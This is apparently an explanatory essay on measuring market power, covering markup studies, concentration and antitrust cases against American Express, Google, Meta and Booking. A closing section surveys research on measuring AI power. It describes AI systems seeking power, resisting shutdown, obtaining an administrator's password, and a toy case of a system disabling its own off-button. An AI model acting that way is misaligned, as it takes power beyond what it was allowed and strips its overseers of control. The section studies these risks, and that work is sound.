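In *The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications* (2020), De Loecker, Eeckhout and Unger applied the production method to the accounts of American public companies from 1955 to 2016. Such companies employed 29 percent of private-sector workers in 2000. For the variable input, they used "cost of goods sold", an accounting item that combines materials, energy and the labour used directly in production. They estimated output elasticities by sector and period, and weighted each company's markup by its sales.

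The average markup rose from 21 percent above marginal cost in 1980 to 61 percent in 2016. The first version of this estimate, in De Loecker and Eeckhout (2017), was a rise from 18 to 67 percent. The median markup stayed flat, while the markup at the 90th percentile rose from 50 to 150 percent above marginal cost. About two thirds of the rise in the average came from sales shifting to companies with high markups.

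The average markup depends heavily on how companies are weighted. Suppose two bakeries each spend $100 on inputs, with an output elasticity of 1 and markups of 1.2 and 3. Their sales are $120 and $300, so the average markup is 2.49 if weighted by sales but only 2.1 if weighted by cost. De Loecker and colleagues also tried adding up the companies' accounts before calculating a markup, which has much the same effect as weighting by cost. The increase in the average markup was then only about half as large as with sales weights. They prefer sales weights because these capture the shift towards high-markup companies.

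The economist Susanto Basu objected that markups this high imply implausible profits. If average cost equalled marginal cost, a markup of 1.61 would mean profits of 1 − 1/1.61, or 38 percent of sales, but De Loecker and colleagues found that profits had risen from about 1 percent of sales to 8 percent. They replied that overhead keeps average cost well above marginal cost, and that the calculation is not valid for an average of very different companies. The reply is sound, but it makes the result depend heavily on treating overhead as a fixed cost.

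### Which costs are variable

James Traina questioned that treatment in 2018. Companies report overhead as "selling, general and administrative expenses", which include advertising and the pay of both sales staff and executives. Some of this spending rises with output. Traina counted it as variable and found only a modest rise in markups.

By a rough calculation, counting overhead as a variable cost about halves the measured rise in markups between 1980 and 2016. Overhead grew from 15 to 21 percent of total costs over that period. If capital took a steady 10 percent of total costs and profits rose from 1 to 8 percent of sales, the ratio of sales to cost of goods sold rose from 1.35 to 1.58, or 17 percent. With overhead added to the cost of goods sold, the ratio rose from 1.12 to 1.21, or 8 percent.

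De Loecker and colleagues point out that companies with more overhead also tend to earn higher profits, which would not happen if companies had raised their markups only to recover overhead. They concede that some costs, such as early research, may predate a company's appearance in the data. But those unrecorded costs would have had to grow from about 1 percent of later sales to 8 percent to account for the higher profits.

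### Revenue in place of quantity

A more basic problem is that the output elasticity should be based on loaves of bread, but company accounts record only money. A markup of 1.5 means the bakery faces a demand elasticity of 3. To sell 0.9 percent more bread, it must cut its price by 0.3 percent, so its revenue rises by only 0.6 percent. An economist who used revenue to measure output would put 0.6 into the formula instead of 0.9 and get a markup of exactly 1.

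Bond, Hashemi and colleagues (2021), in *Some unpleasant markup arithmetic*, showed that this happens to every firm that maximises its profit. Such a firm expands until another dollar spent on inputs brings in just one more dollar of revenue, so the formula gives 1 however much market power the firm has. In practice, economists adjust revenue for industry-wide prices and estimate one elasticity for a whole sector, so their results differ from 1. But Bond, Hashemi and colleagues (2020), in an earlier version of the paper, concluded that when markups differ between firms, economists cannot estimate the elasticity consistently without data on quantities.

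The trend in markups may be more reliable than their level. If the estimated elasticity is wrong by the same proportion every year, the markup will be too, but its growth rate will still be correct. De Loecker and colleagues found a similar rise when they fixed the elasticity at 0.85 throughout. In a later review, *The Macroeconomics of Market Power*, De Loecker and Eeckhout maintain that output elasticities have not risen and so cannot explain the higher markups.

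A fall in the true elasticity would be more damaging. Suppose the bakery buys automatic ovens, which reduce its spending on other inputs to $50,000 and its output elasticity to 0.75. Its markup is still 1.5, but an economist who kept the elasticity at 0.9 would report 1.8. The published estimates show little change in elasticities, but they come from revenue data, so they are not a strong check on whether true elasticities have fallen.

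### Labour or materials

If the method works, every input a firm can freely adjust should give the same markup. Suppose the bakery spends $25,000 on labour and $35,000 on materials, with output elasticities of 0.375 and 0.525. Either input gives a markup of 1.5. If the bakery then switches to ready-made dough, it might spend $20,000 on labour and $40,000 on materials. With the old elasticities, its markup would be 1.88 calculated from labour and 1.31 calculated from materials.

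Devesh Raval ran this test on manufacturers in several countries in 2022. In every dataset, plants with high markups when measured by labour tended to have low markups when measured by materials, and the two measures moved in opposite directions over time. He thought this was probably because firms differ in how productively they use each input. De Loecker and colleagues found similar trends with both inputs in the American manufacturing census, so the choice of input does not always reverse the trend. But a court would need to know which input to trust for a particular company.

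For wholesalers, the census records wages but not the cost of the goods they buy. De Loecker and colleagues estimated that the average price in that sector was 14 times marginal cost in 1982 and 6 times in 2012. Wholesalers could not charge that much and keep their customers, and the accounts of publicly traded wholesalers gave a ratio of around 1.15.

### The missing companies

The most damaging criticism comes from applying the same method to a different sample. Benkard, Miller and Yurukoglu (2026), in a comment also titled *The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications*, found that the original article's code had dropped 27 percent of the available observations and that the article did not disclose this. Most of the dropped observations lacked a figure for overhead, which the markup formula does not use. American accounting rules do not require companies to report overhead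 separately, and Ford, Delta and UPS have not always done so.

With these observations restored, the average markup still reached about 1.6 in 2016, but nearly all of the increase came from finance and insurance. The database counts a bank's interest income as sales but usually leaves its interest payments out of the cost of goods sold. Fannie Mae, the mortgage company, saw its measured markup rise from 2.67 in 2011 to 21.3 in 2016.

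| Estimate | 1980s | Latest year |
|---|---|---|
| De Loecker and Eeckhout, first version | 1.18 | 1.67 |
| De Loecker and colleagues, weighted by sales | 1.21 | 1.61 |
| The same data, added up before calculating | About 1.15 | About 1.35 |
| Benkard and colleagues, without finance | Just under 1.30 | About 1.35 |

When Benkard and colleagues weighted by cost as well, they found little or no change. They also found that markups within existing companies had fallen on average, but that the shift of sales towards high-markup companies more than offset this fall.

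In October 2025 De Loecker and colleagues replied that a few small pharmaceutical companies with high costs and almost no sales had distorted the new results. Benkard and colleagues then removed the whole industry, and the results barely changed. This answers the reply, but the original sample may have a better defence. A company that does not report overhead separately may include some of it in its cost of goods sold, which would make its markup look too low compared with the others. That could justify leaving such companies out, but not doing so without saying so. It also means neither sample measures the same thing for every company.

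### Cars and groceries

Studies of single industries mostly use the demand method, with better data on prices and quantities. Miller (2024) reviews several in *Industrial Organization and The Rise of Market Power*. Paul Grieco, Charles Murry and Ali Yurukoglu studied new cars sold in the United States from 1980 to 2018, using sales, prices and surveys of which car each buyer would have chosen second. Real prices rose, but cars improved so much that estimated markups fell substantially and buyers received a larger share of the gains.

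Döpper, MacKay and colleagues (2024), in *Rising Markups and the Role of Consumer Preferences*, found that markups across more than 100 categories of consumer products rose by about 30 percent between 2006 and 2019. Real prices increased only slightly, so most of the change came from lower marginal costs. They also found that consumers became less sensitive to price (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Not the worst news…*, 2024).

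These two explanations have to be taken together. Suppose a box of cereal sells for $4, costs $3 to make and faces a demand elasticity of 4. If the cost drops to $2.30 and the elasticity stays the same, the most profitable price falls to $3.07 and the markup, the ratio of price to cost, is unchanged. For the price to stay at $4, the elasticity must fall to about 2.35, which raises the markup by about 30 percent, to 1.74. Döpper and colleagues inferred the costs from the estimated elasticities, so the lower costs are not separate evidence. If the makers had begun to collude, the true costs would be even lower than the inferred ones.

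A markup can also rise while buyers gain. If the demand curve for the cereal were a straight line, the maker would pass on half of the 70-cent saving and charge $3.65. The markup would rise from 1.33 to 1.59, although every buyer would pay less.

### Why concentration can rise and fall at once

Economists are similarly divided over the evidence on concentration. Akimitsu reviews the main studies. Gustavo Grullon and colleagues found that more than three quarters of American industries became more concentrated after the late 1990s, and David Autor and colleagues found increases across most sectors since the early 1980s. But Esteban Rossi-Hansberg and colleagues found that local concentration fell between 1990 and 2014 while national concentration rose. Lanier Benkard, Yurukoglu and Anthony Zhang found that the median HHI fell between 1994 and 2019 in narrow product markets, defined as an antitrust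 agency might define them.

These findings can all be true at once. In a hypothetical sector, ten products have equal sales, and each is made by two equal firms that make nothing else. The HHI is 5,000 for each product but only 500 for the sector, because the sector has twenty firms. Five efficient firms then expand into all ten products, drive out the rest, and each take a fifth of every market. Buyers of any one product now have five sellers to choose from instead of two, so the HHI for each product falls to 2,000, while the HHI for the sector rises to 2,000.

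An abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Concentration in product markets* (2021) essentially attributes the downward trend in concentration to efficient firms finding it cheaper to enter neighbouring markets. The same abstract classes 42.2 percent of the markets as highly concentrated, so the downward trend does not mean that most buyers have plenty of choice. The study covers consumer products and leaves out what businesses buy from each other. Five firms that compete in ten markets may also be more reluctant to undercut one another than firms that compete in only one, since a price war could spread to all ten.

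Figures for narrow markets are better evidence of market power than sector figures, because competition in shampoo doesn't help a buyer of cereal. Sector figures are more relevant to worries about the political influence of large companies.

Carl Shapiro and Ali Yurukoglu concluded that the evidence on concentration, markups and mergers does not show a widespread decline in competition. The Sling, a competition policy site, objects that no economy-wide decline could meet their standard of proof. The objection has some force, because weak evidence of a decline is not evidence that competition has held up. But anyone who wants to change the law on the grounds that competition has declined still has to demonstrate the decline.

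### Markups as a legal test

Markups are not ready to replace market shares as a general threshold. If the bakery's true output elasticity were 0.8 instead of 0.9, its Lerner index would be 0.25 instead of 0.33. Economists cannot estimate the elasticity that precisely, so they could not reliably tell whether the bakery exceeded a legal limit of 0.3. Even with better data, software companies would exceed almost any limit because their marginal costs are so low, and the cereal maker might break the law by cutting its costs and its price together.

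A markup is more useful as evidence in a particular case, because an agency can demand a company's internal records and investigate why its markup changed. A rise is good evidence of power if it happened because a rival disappeared, but not if it happened because of a new factory.

To settle the dispute over the national trend, economists need to test the methods. Electricity would be a good first test because engineers know how much fuel each power station burns per unit of output, so economists can calculate marginal cost without using either method. They could estimate the same stations' markups from demand, from production using quantities, and from production using revenue alone, then compare the results with the known figures. If the revenue version tracked changes in the true markup, economists could put more trust in the long series from company accounts. They would still have to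 agree in advance on which companies to include and how to classify overhead.

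## Platforms, free services and ecosystems

Markups and market shares are hard to apply to a company that serves two groups of customers and charges one of them little or nothing. Credit card networks charge shops and reward shoppers, and Facebook charges advertisers but not users. Courts have had to decide which group's price matters, and what to count when users pay nothing.

### American Express and the two sides of a card payment

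Economists call a business a two-sided platform if it brings two groups together and at least one of them values it more when the other is larger. Payment cards are an example, because shoppers prefer a card that many shops accept and shops prefer one that many shoppers carry. American Express charged shops more than its rivals did and spent much of the money on rewards for cardholders. Its contracts stopped shops from offering customers a discount for using a card with lower shop fees, or steering them towards one in other ways.

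In *Ohio v. American Express* (2018), the Supreme Court upheld these contracts by five votes to four. It put shops and cardholders in a single market because a card network must sell each payment to both at once. The challengers therefore had to show harm to the two groups combined. The Court did not apply this rule to every business with two kinds of customer. It left out newspapers, which sell to readers and advertisers, because most readers don't care how many advertisers there are.

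The best reason for considering both groups is that losing customers in one can drive away customers in the other. A card network might charge $2 on a $100 purchase that costs it $1 to process. If it raised the fee by 5 percent, to $2.10, its profit would rise unless it lost at least 9.1 percent of its purchases. It would therefore still gain if shops with 6 percent of those purchases stopped taking the card. But the card would then be less useful, and if cardholders moved 4 percent of their remaining purchases elsewhere, total volume would fall by 9.8 percent and the fee increase would reduce the network's profit.

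Justice Stephen Breyer objected in dissent that a market should contain substitutes. Services to shops and services to cardholders are complements, like petrol and tyres, so adding cardholders to the market does not show who else could serve the shops. His objection seems right. The calculation above concerns only the fee to shops but still accounts for cardholders' reactions, so a court can consider those reactions without combining the two groups in one market.

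Combining cardholders and merchants into one market can also hide who pays. Suppose the network raises its fee on a $100 purchase from $2 to $3 and gives the extra dollar to the cardholder. Its net price stays the same. A shop that makes half its sales on the card and passes on the cost to everyone will raise its prices by about 0.5 percent. Cardholders then gain about 50 cents on the purchase, while customers who pay cash lose about 50 cents. The combined market leaves out the cash customers because they are neither cardholders nor merchants. The trial judge had found that American Express did not return all of its fee increases as rewards, but the majority wanted proof that the net price was above the competitive level.

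A Delaware judge took the ruling further in 2020, when the Justice Department tried to stop Sabre, a booking system linking airlines and travel agents, from buying Farelogix, which sold software only to airlines. He held that a two-sided platform could compete only with other two-sided platforms, although he found that the two companies saw each other as competitors to some extent. The companies abandoned the deal after British regulators blocked it, and an appeals court vacated his ruling. The European Commission's 2024 notice on market definition is more flexible, allowing either one market for the whole platform or separate but related markets for each group of users.

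### Testing a market with no price

The hypothetical monopolist test usually involves a 5 percent price rise, but 5 percent of zero is zero. Economists supporting the FTC's appeal against Meta point out in their *Brief for Amici Curiae Professors of Economics in Support of Reversal* (2026) that any charge would be an infinite percentage increase. A one-cent charge might drive people away only because they dislike entering their card details, which would reveal little about rival services.

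One alternative is to ask whether a sole supplier would profit from a small but significant and lasting cut in quality. Another is to ask the same question about an increase in what users give up, such as personal data or time watching advertisements. In 2014 China's Supreme People's Court suggested the quality test in a dispute between the software companies Qihoo 360 and Tencent.

The Commission's 2024 notice includes the quality test as an option, alongside evidence on what a product does, how people use it and how hard it is to switch. The Commission treats privacy as part of quality. It doesn't set out a separate test for how much data or attention users give up, or specify how large the fall in quality should be. The EU's General Court had accepted the quality test in 2022, in a case about Google's Android system, without requiring a precise figure.

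The lack of a figure matters because quality has no natural unit. Suppose an hour on a free app is worth $1 to a user before counting the annoyance of advertisements. The app shows 20 advertisements an hour, and each one annoys the user as much as losing half a cent, so the hour is worth 90 cents. Increasing advertising by 5 percent adds one advertisement, but it would take nine more to reduce the value of the hour by 5 percent.

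| Change | Advertisements per hour | Fall in use that would make it unprofitable |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent more advertising | 21 | More than 4.8 percent |
| 5 percent less value to the user | 29 | More than 31 percent |

The last column assumes that advertisers pay the same for each advertisement however many there are. But more advertisements would probably lower the price, and users would differ in how much they minded them. An agency would have to measure both effects, and might still define the market differently depending on which 5 percent change it tested.

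### Google's experiment with worse results

In the 2024 search case, Judge Mehta did not need such a test to find that Google had monopoly power. Google handled about 89 percent of searches overall and nearly 95 percent on phones. It argued that it also competed with sites such as Amazon and Expedia, where people search for products and flights. Mehta left those sites out of the market because they answer only some kinds of questions, while people use a general search engine for almost anything. He also found high barriers to entry, including the cost of building a search engine and Google's contracts to be the default on phones and browsers.

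The most revealing evidence was a 2020 Google study, which indicated that the company could make its search results significantly worse without losing search revenue. The study was close to the quality version of the hypothetical monopolist test because Google already had most of the market. It could have understated the eventual loss, since users may be slow to notice poor results, but it was still better evidence than most courts get.

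In September 2025, Mehta refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell notes that the rise of generative AI played an important part in that decision. Google appealed in January 2026, according to Gulf News' *Monopoly case*.

### Where Facebook's users went

The FTC had a harder case against Meta. It claimed that Meta had kept a monopoly in "personal social networking" by buying Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014. It included only four apps in this market, Meta's Facebook and Instagram, Snapchat and the much smaller MeWe. Judge James Boasberg rejected this market definition in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* of 18 November 2025. He found that posts from friends took up only 17 percent of the time Americans spent on Facebook and 7 percent of the time they spent on Instagram. Most of the rest went to videos from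 strangers, much like those on TikTok and YouTube.

Boasberg relied heavily on one experiment and four occasions when an app became unavailable.

| Event | Result |
|---|---|
| Payment experiment | People paid to use Facebook or Instagram less turned disproportionately to Meta's other app, TikTok, YouTube and Snapchat |
| Meta outage, 2021 | TikTok gained the most time, then YouTube; Snapchat gained less than a third as much as TikTok |
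| India's TikTok ban, 2020 | After nine months, time on Facebook was up over 60 percent and on Instagram 150 percent |
| American TikTok shutdown, 2025 | Instagram use rose 58 to 72 percent, and Facebook use 10 to 12 percent |
| YouTube outage, 2018 | Time on Facebook rose 7 percent |

The economist John List, an expert for Meta, ran the payment experiment on 6,000 people. He offered a randomly chosen group $4 for each hour they cut from their use of Facebook or Instagram, and they cut it by about two thirds. To adjust for how much they already used each app, he divided its share of the freed time by its share of their phone time before the payments. TikTok's share of the freed time was 2.7 times its earlier share, whether people were cutting back on Facebook or Instagram.

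A high ratio shows that people particularly liked TikTok as an alternative, but it does not show that many of them switched. If TikTok had taken up 2 percent of someone's phone time, a ratio of 2.7 would mean it received only 5.4 percent of the freed time. The American Antitrust Institute (2026), a research and advocacy group, objects that Boasberg treated this kind of evidence as decisive.

The outages have a similar limitation, because even a complete monopolist's customers do something else when its product is unavailable. Boasberg accepted that none of the evidence measured how users respond to a small fall in quality. He thought the shifts were large enough to matter anyway, and noted that Meta had spent about $4 billion in 2024 on Reels, which competes with TikTok. The Indian figures are the strongest evidence because they cover nine months. List compared India with a weighted average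 of similar countries, where Facebook use did not change and Instagram use rose by only about 25 percent. TikTok clearly took a lot of users' time from Meta, but that does not establish whether TikTok limited how far Meta could let the quality of its apps fall.

### Advertisements and friends' posts

The FTC argued that Meta had made its apps worse by adding ads. Boasberg replied that the ads had become more relevant and the apps had improved in other ways. A product can improve every year and still be worse than it would be under competition, and he left open the possibility that this was true of Meta's apps.

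Facebook users who saw no advertisements spent only 7 percent more time on the app. Boasberg inferred that advertisements do users little harm. The *Brief for Amici Curiae Professors of Economics in Support of Reversal* argues that such a weak response is consistent with monopoly power, because Meta had little to gain by showing fewer.

Neither side can conclude much from this figure. If time on the app falls in a straight line as advertising increases, 1 percent more advertising reduces the time users spend on Facebook by about 0.07 percent. If advertisers paid a fixed amount for each advertisement, Meta would profit by adding more until a 1 percent increase in advertising reduced users' time by 1 percent. Meta stopped far short of that point, perhaps because more advertisements would lower their price or drive users away over a longer period. The figure does not show whether those users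 had alternatives to Facebook.

The FTC's best argument was that Meta competed in two markets. It compared Meta to a town's only supermarket, which starts selling pet food and then competes with pet shops, while shoppers still have nowhere else to buy groceries. The economists supporting the appeal add that the court should have looked for the market in which Meta's acquisitions had reduced competition. Judge Mehta had reasoned similarly about Google when he left Amazon out of the market, even though it competes with Google for shopping searches.

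Boasberg replied that people had moved from Facebook to TikTok before Meta offered Reels, so TikTok must have replaced some of the time they spent on friends' posts. Facebook had also shown some users 20 percent more posts from friends and others 20 percent fewer, and neither change had much effect on the time they spent. Most users probably did not care much about a few more or fewer posts. A lack of alternatives might explain why the reduction had little effect, but it would not explain why the increase had little effect too.

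A minority of users, however, use Facebook mainly to follow people they know. TikTok has a tab for friends' videos, but its users spend only about 1 percent of their time there. If Meta could identify this minority and show them more advertisements, they might form a separate market. The FTC's expert, Scott Hemphill, could not measure whether they received a significantly worse deal, so the argument failed for lack of evidence.

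### Minutes, users and the date of the test

Boasberg also had to choose how to measure each app's share. If everyone has all the apps, counting users gives each app the same share, even if people spend two minutes on one and two hours on another. He preferred time spent, which is closely related to advertising revenue and is the measure the companies use most. Time spent is biased toward video, because watching a video takes longer than looking at a photograph, so he checked it against the number of users.

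| Apps counted with Meta's | Measure | Meta's share |
|---|---|---|
| Snapchat, MeWe, TikTok and YouTube | Time | About 30 percent |
| The same, without YouTube | Time | 54 percent (Hemphill) or 42 percent (outside data) |
| The same, without YouTube | Daily users | 62 percent (Hemphill) or 56 percent (outside data) |

Boasberg was less sure that YouTube belonged in Meta's market than that TikTok did, but he thought the FTC would lose with or without YouTube, because American courts rarely find monopoly power at shares like Meta's and Meta's share was falling. He gave the outside data less weight because it had known inaccuracies.

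These shares describe the market at about the time of the trial in 2025, more than four years after the FTC sued. The statute the FTC relied on lets a court stop a company that "is violating, or is about to violate" the law, so Boasberg required proof that Meta currently had monopoly power. His reading fits the wording, and breaking up a company makes less sense if competition has already returned. But his reading also gives a monopolist a reason to delay, because the monopolist keeps its profits while the case goes on and may win if a new rival arrives before the trial.

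The FTC appealed in January 2026. Koenig (2026) reported in May, in *FTC Tells DC Circ. That Meta Monopoly Judge Botched Timing*, that the agency argues the court should have judged Meta's power as of the date of the lawsuit. Even if the FTC wins that point, it will still have to define a market in which Meta had monopoly power in December 2020, when fewer Americans used TikTok and Meta had barely begun to offer Reels. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) noted in a brief supporting Meta, filed on 27 August, that the appeals court had not yet scheduled oral argument. The FTC was still pressing its case in October, according to MediaPost's *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta* (2026).

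### Ecosystems and the Booking case

Some companies sell a group of products that work better together, which lawyers and economists call an ecosystem. A customer might own a phone, a watch, earphones and online storage from one company. If a rival's phone is worth $50 more to her at the same price, but switching would make each of her other three products worth $20 less to her, she will stay. The company could have only 30 percent of the market for each product and still have considerable power over her. The Digital Markets Act's gatekeeper thresholds would not measure this power either, because they count users of one service at a time.

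The company has less power over someone who owns none of its products yet. It may have to offer her a cheap first phone to win her business, and the discount could make up for the higher prices she pays later. This works only if she foresees those prices and has another ecosystem to choose from.

The European Commission applied an ecosystem theory in September 2023 when it stopped Booking, a hotel reservation site, from buying eTraveli, which sells flights online. Booking had more than 60 percent of online hotel reservations, according to Commission data reported by the travel site Tragento. The Commission expected more people to buy their flights from Booking and then stay to reserve a room, which would make it harder for other hotel sites to win customers.

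The EU's General Court upheld the ban on 9 September 2026, though it rejected important parts of the Commission's evidence. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *The General Court upholds the prohibition of Booking’s acquisition of Etraveli Group* (2026) explains that errors in the Commission's calculations meant Booking's hotel share might rise by only a few tenths of a percent. The Commission had also not established that hotels would leave rival sites or pay Booking higher commissions. The judges nevertheless thought the merger would make Booking's position harder to challenge, for two reasons:

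1. More customers attract more hotels, which attract more customers, and Booking was already far ahead of its rivals. Even a small gain in share could strengthen this effect.
2. Flights were one of the few ways of finding hotel customers that Booking did not yet dominate. Rival hotel sites would struggle to assemble a similar combination of services.

The argument about small gains is weaker than the argument about flights. If Booking gained 0.3 points from many tiny rivals, the HHI would rise by only about 36 points, well below the usual thresholds. If each point gained then led to another half a point, and so on, the total gain would be 0.3/(1 − 0.5), or 0.6 points. To reach even 3 points, each point would have to lead to another 0.9. The argument about flights does not require Booking's share to rise, because without the merger Booking might have lost part of its 60 percent to a rival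 that sold flights.

Booking's lawyer told the court that the Commission had created an "efficiency offense" by objecting to a convenient service, according to ION Analytics' *Booking tells EU court Etraveli prohibition punishes ‘efficiencies’*. The judges answered that a merger is not in itself competition on the merits, even if customers like what the merged company offers. The distinction is reasonable because Booking could have built up its own flight business. But the merger would have given customers the convenience sooner, while the harm depended on a rival that might never have appeared. The Commission and the court accepted that risk without quantifying either the benefit or the harm.

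The law firm Weil (2026) regards the judgment as significant support for ecosystem theories ahead of the new merger guidelines. Booking was already dominant in hotels, so the judgment does not show that these theories would succeed against a company with a modest share of every product.

### Faults in the market and faults in the share

A better market boundary would have removed the fault in *American Express*, because a market for services to shops would have focused the inquiry on the firms that shops could turn to. The zero-price problem also begins with the market boundary, because the usual test for drawing it needs a price. In the Meta case, much depended on whether the market included TikTok, which was a close substitute for Reels but a poor one for news of a friend's wedding. Boasberg wrote that because the choice is binary, "every market share" is "mismeasured".

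Even with a perfect market boundary, a company's share depends on what is counted. Estimates of Meta's share of the same five apps run from 42 to 62 percent, on both sides of the 50 percent line that European courts treat as evidence of dominance. A better boundary would also help little with Booking, because an exact share of hotel reservations could still fail to show how much harder the company would be to challenge once it controlled a leading flight site.

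For free services, the most useful evidence may be how users respond when a company makes its product slightly worse. Large platforms constantly run experiments on their users, and an agency with legal powers could demand the results. It would need experiments that lasted long enough for people to find alternatives. It would also need separate results for users with different needs, because an average over everyone on Facebook could hide a group with no alternative.

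## Choosing a measure of an AI system's power

An AI system has no price to compare with a competitive level, so researchers who want to limit its power have had to define power in other ways. They worry that a capable system with almost any goal would find it useful to gain resources and avoid being switched off. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, argues that a system whose goal conflicted with ours would therefore probably resist correction. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, suggest discouraging AI systems from gaining more power than they need, for example by applying a penalty during training:

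score = task reward − λ × power gained

Suppose an AI assistant could finish a job slightly sooner, for an extra reward of 0.1, by obtaining an administrator's password. If the password counts as one unit of power, any penalty weight λ above 0.1 outweighs the extra reward. But if the measure of power misses the password, raising λ does nothing to discourage the assistant from obtaining it.

### Empowerment

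In 2005 the computer scientists Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv defined empowerment as the most information that an agent's actions can carry about what it later observes:

E = max I(A; O), where I(A; O) = H(O) − H(O|A)

A is the agent's sequence of actions and O is its later observation. H(O) is the uncertainty about that observation, in bits, and H(O|A) is the uncertainty that remains once the actions are known. The maximum is taken over all the ways the agent could choose its actions. Engineers call this maximum the capacity of the channel from actions to observations. An agent that can reliably bring about any of k observations has an empowerment of log₂ k bits. If the agent landed in a random cell whatever it did, its empowerment would be 0, however many cells it visited.

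Some evidence suggests that empowerment captures what people worry about. Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Empowered Agents*, trained agents to seek situations from which they could carry out many skills. In the survival game Crafter, this led agents to do things such as build a house. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) argues on theoretical grounds that seeking empowerment often looks like seeking power, though it assumes an agent with unlimited computing resources.

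Exact empowerment is hard to compute outside small environments, so many researchers use effective empowerment, which drops the maximum and uses the actions the agent tends to take. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) describes a way to estimate it from text records of what an agent did and observed.

### POWER and attainable utility preservation

Turner's measure, which he writes in capitals as POWER, averages how well an agent could do over many possible goals:

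POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V(s) − R(s)]

Each goal assigns a reward R to every state. V(s) is the most reward the agent could expect to collect from state s onwards, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ per step. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent receives that reward whatever it does next, and E averages over a chosen distribution of goals. If an agent can move to any one of k cells and stay there, and the cells' rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, its POWER is k/(k + 1), which is 0.5 for one cell and 0.8 for four.

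The same reasoning explains why an agent might avoid shutdown. If it can either switch off or stay on and choose among three other outcomes, each of the four is equally likely to be the best under a random goal, so staying on is better for three quarters of goals. Turner proved results of this kind for a wide range of environments. The philosophers David Thorstad and Christian Tarsney, among others, object that the results depend on the assumed distribution of goals.

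Turner also proposed a penalty, attainable utility preservation (AUP). The agent has a main task and n auxiliary goals, which can be random. Its reward for taking action a in state s becomes

R(s, a) − (λ/n) · Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Qᵢ(s, a) is how well the agent could do on auxiliary goal i after taking action a, and ∅ means doing nothing for one step. The penalty applies to any change in the agent's abilities, including a loss. It made agents more cautious about side effects in small grid worlds and in larger environments based on the Game of Life, a simulation of cells that live and die by fixed rules.

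### Measuring human power instead

A different approach is to measure what people can do and train the AI system to protect or increase it. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, proposed counting the goals a person can attain, with more weight on goals that the person can attain reliably. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derive a similar measure mostly from axioms. If C(g) is the probability that a person attains goal g, discounted for delay, the person's power in bits is

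I = log₂ Σ C(g)²

The sum covers all possible goals, so the system doesn't need to know which goals the person has. The preferred exponent is 2, though any number above 1 is allowed. Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has 1 bit of power. Someone who can choose only between two coin tosses, each with two different outcomes, can attain any one of the four outcomes with probability ½, and so has log₂(4 × ½²) = 0 bits.

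They combine people's power with the formula

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ·I)

where the sum now covers people, and a higher ξ gives more protection to those with the least power. They then sum P over future periods, giving extra weight to periods and outcomes in which people have little power.

The 2026 paper works out what a system with this objective would do in simple situations. If people give a wrong order 10 percent of the time and lose 1 percent for each step of delay, the system asks them to confirm once. It usually lets people pause it, but under most assumptions it disables a button that would destroy it, because its help adds to their power. A measure of human power can therefore give an AI system a reason to protect itself. The paper proves these results for toy models and leaves large-scale tests to later work.

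### Compute thresholds in law

Legislators have chosen a much simpler proxy, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has capabilities great enough to pose systemic risk, and it requires the developer to assess and reduce that risk. California's 2025 law on frontier AI sets the threshold at 10²⁶.

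A common estimate of training compute is six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) times the number of words or word fragments in its training data. A model with 100 billion parameters would need 9 × 10²⁴ operations to train on 15 trillion fragments, just below the European threshold, and 1.2 × 10²⁵ to train on 20 trillion, which would exceed it.

The European rule works like the gatekeeper thresholds in the Digital Markets Act. A developer can argue that its model does not pose systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold, and the Commission can designate a model below it. Training compute is easy to count before anyone uses the model, but it is the same whether the finished model answers homework questions or controls a company's bank account.

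### Conditions for a good measure

Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, considers an AI system that can only give advice, and sets four conditions for measuring power in that setting:

1. The measure should not depend on an assumed distribution of goals, because the person has particular goals.
2. It should measure the ability to change outcomes, and not how good the outcomes happen to be.
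3. It should be zero if the advice has no effect, and match the power of a system acting directly if the person always obeys.
4. It should allow a loss of power to be expressed as the gap between what the person could originally have attained and what they attain in practice.

POWER fails the first two conditions, because a locked cell worth 0.9 under every goal would score higher than a free choice among the four cells above. Empowerment fails the fourth, because losing one bit could mean losing access to a broom cupboard or to the front door. These conditions suit someone protecting a known person, but a regulator protecting millions of strangers may have to assume a distribution of goals, even if that approach has faults.

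Oberman defines a person's power by what they can guarantee themselves whatever the system outputs. The system's power is how far it can change events from what would have happened without it.

### The lever and the locked door

A small example shows why the choice of measure matters. Suppose an agent can reach any of four cells and observes only its own position, so its empowerment is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. One cell contains a lever that permanently locks a person's door. The person can reach eight cells when the door is open but only one when it is locked. Pulling the lever reduces the person's empowerment from 3 bits to 0 but leaves the agent's at 2 bits.

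A penalty on gains in empowerment would still miss the harm even if the agent could observe the door. If the agent has time to pull the lever and still reach any cell, it can bring about eight combinations of its position and the door's state, which is 3 bits of empowerment. Once it has locked the door for good, only four combinations remain, and its empowerment falls to 2 bits. The agent used its power to lock the door and has less as a result, so there is no gain to penalize.

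| Measure | Before the lever | After the lever |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's empowerment, observing position | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Agent's empowerment, observing position and door | 3 bits | 2 bits |
| Agent's POWER, with goals about its position | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Person's power if the agent would have left the door alone | 3 bits | 0 bits |
| Person's power if the agent does its worst | 0 bits | 0 bits |

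AUP would also fail to penalize using the lever if the auxiliary goals concerned only the agent's position. If they included the door, locking it would reduce the agent's average attainable reward from 8/9 to 4/5, and the agent would be penalized. But the penalty would be for losing the option of leaving the door open. If the lever could also unlock the door, the agent would lose hardly any options, and the penalty would be close to zero.

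### Which comparisons with antitrust come from the papers

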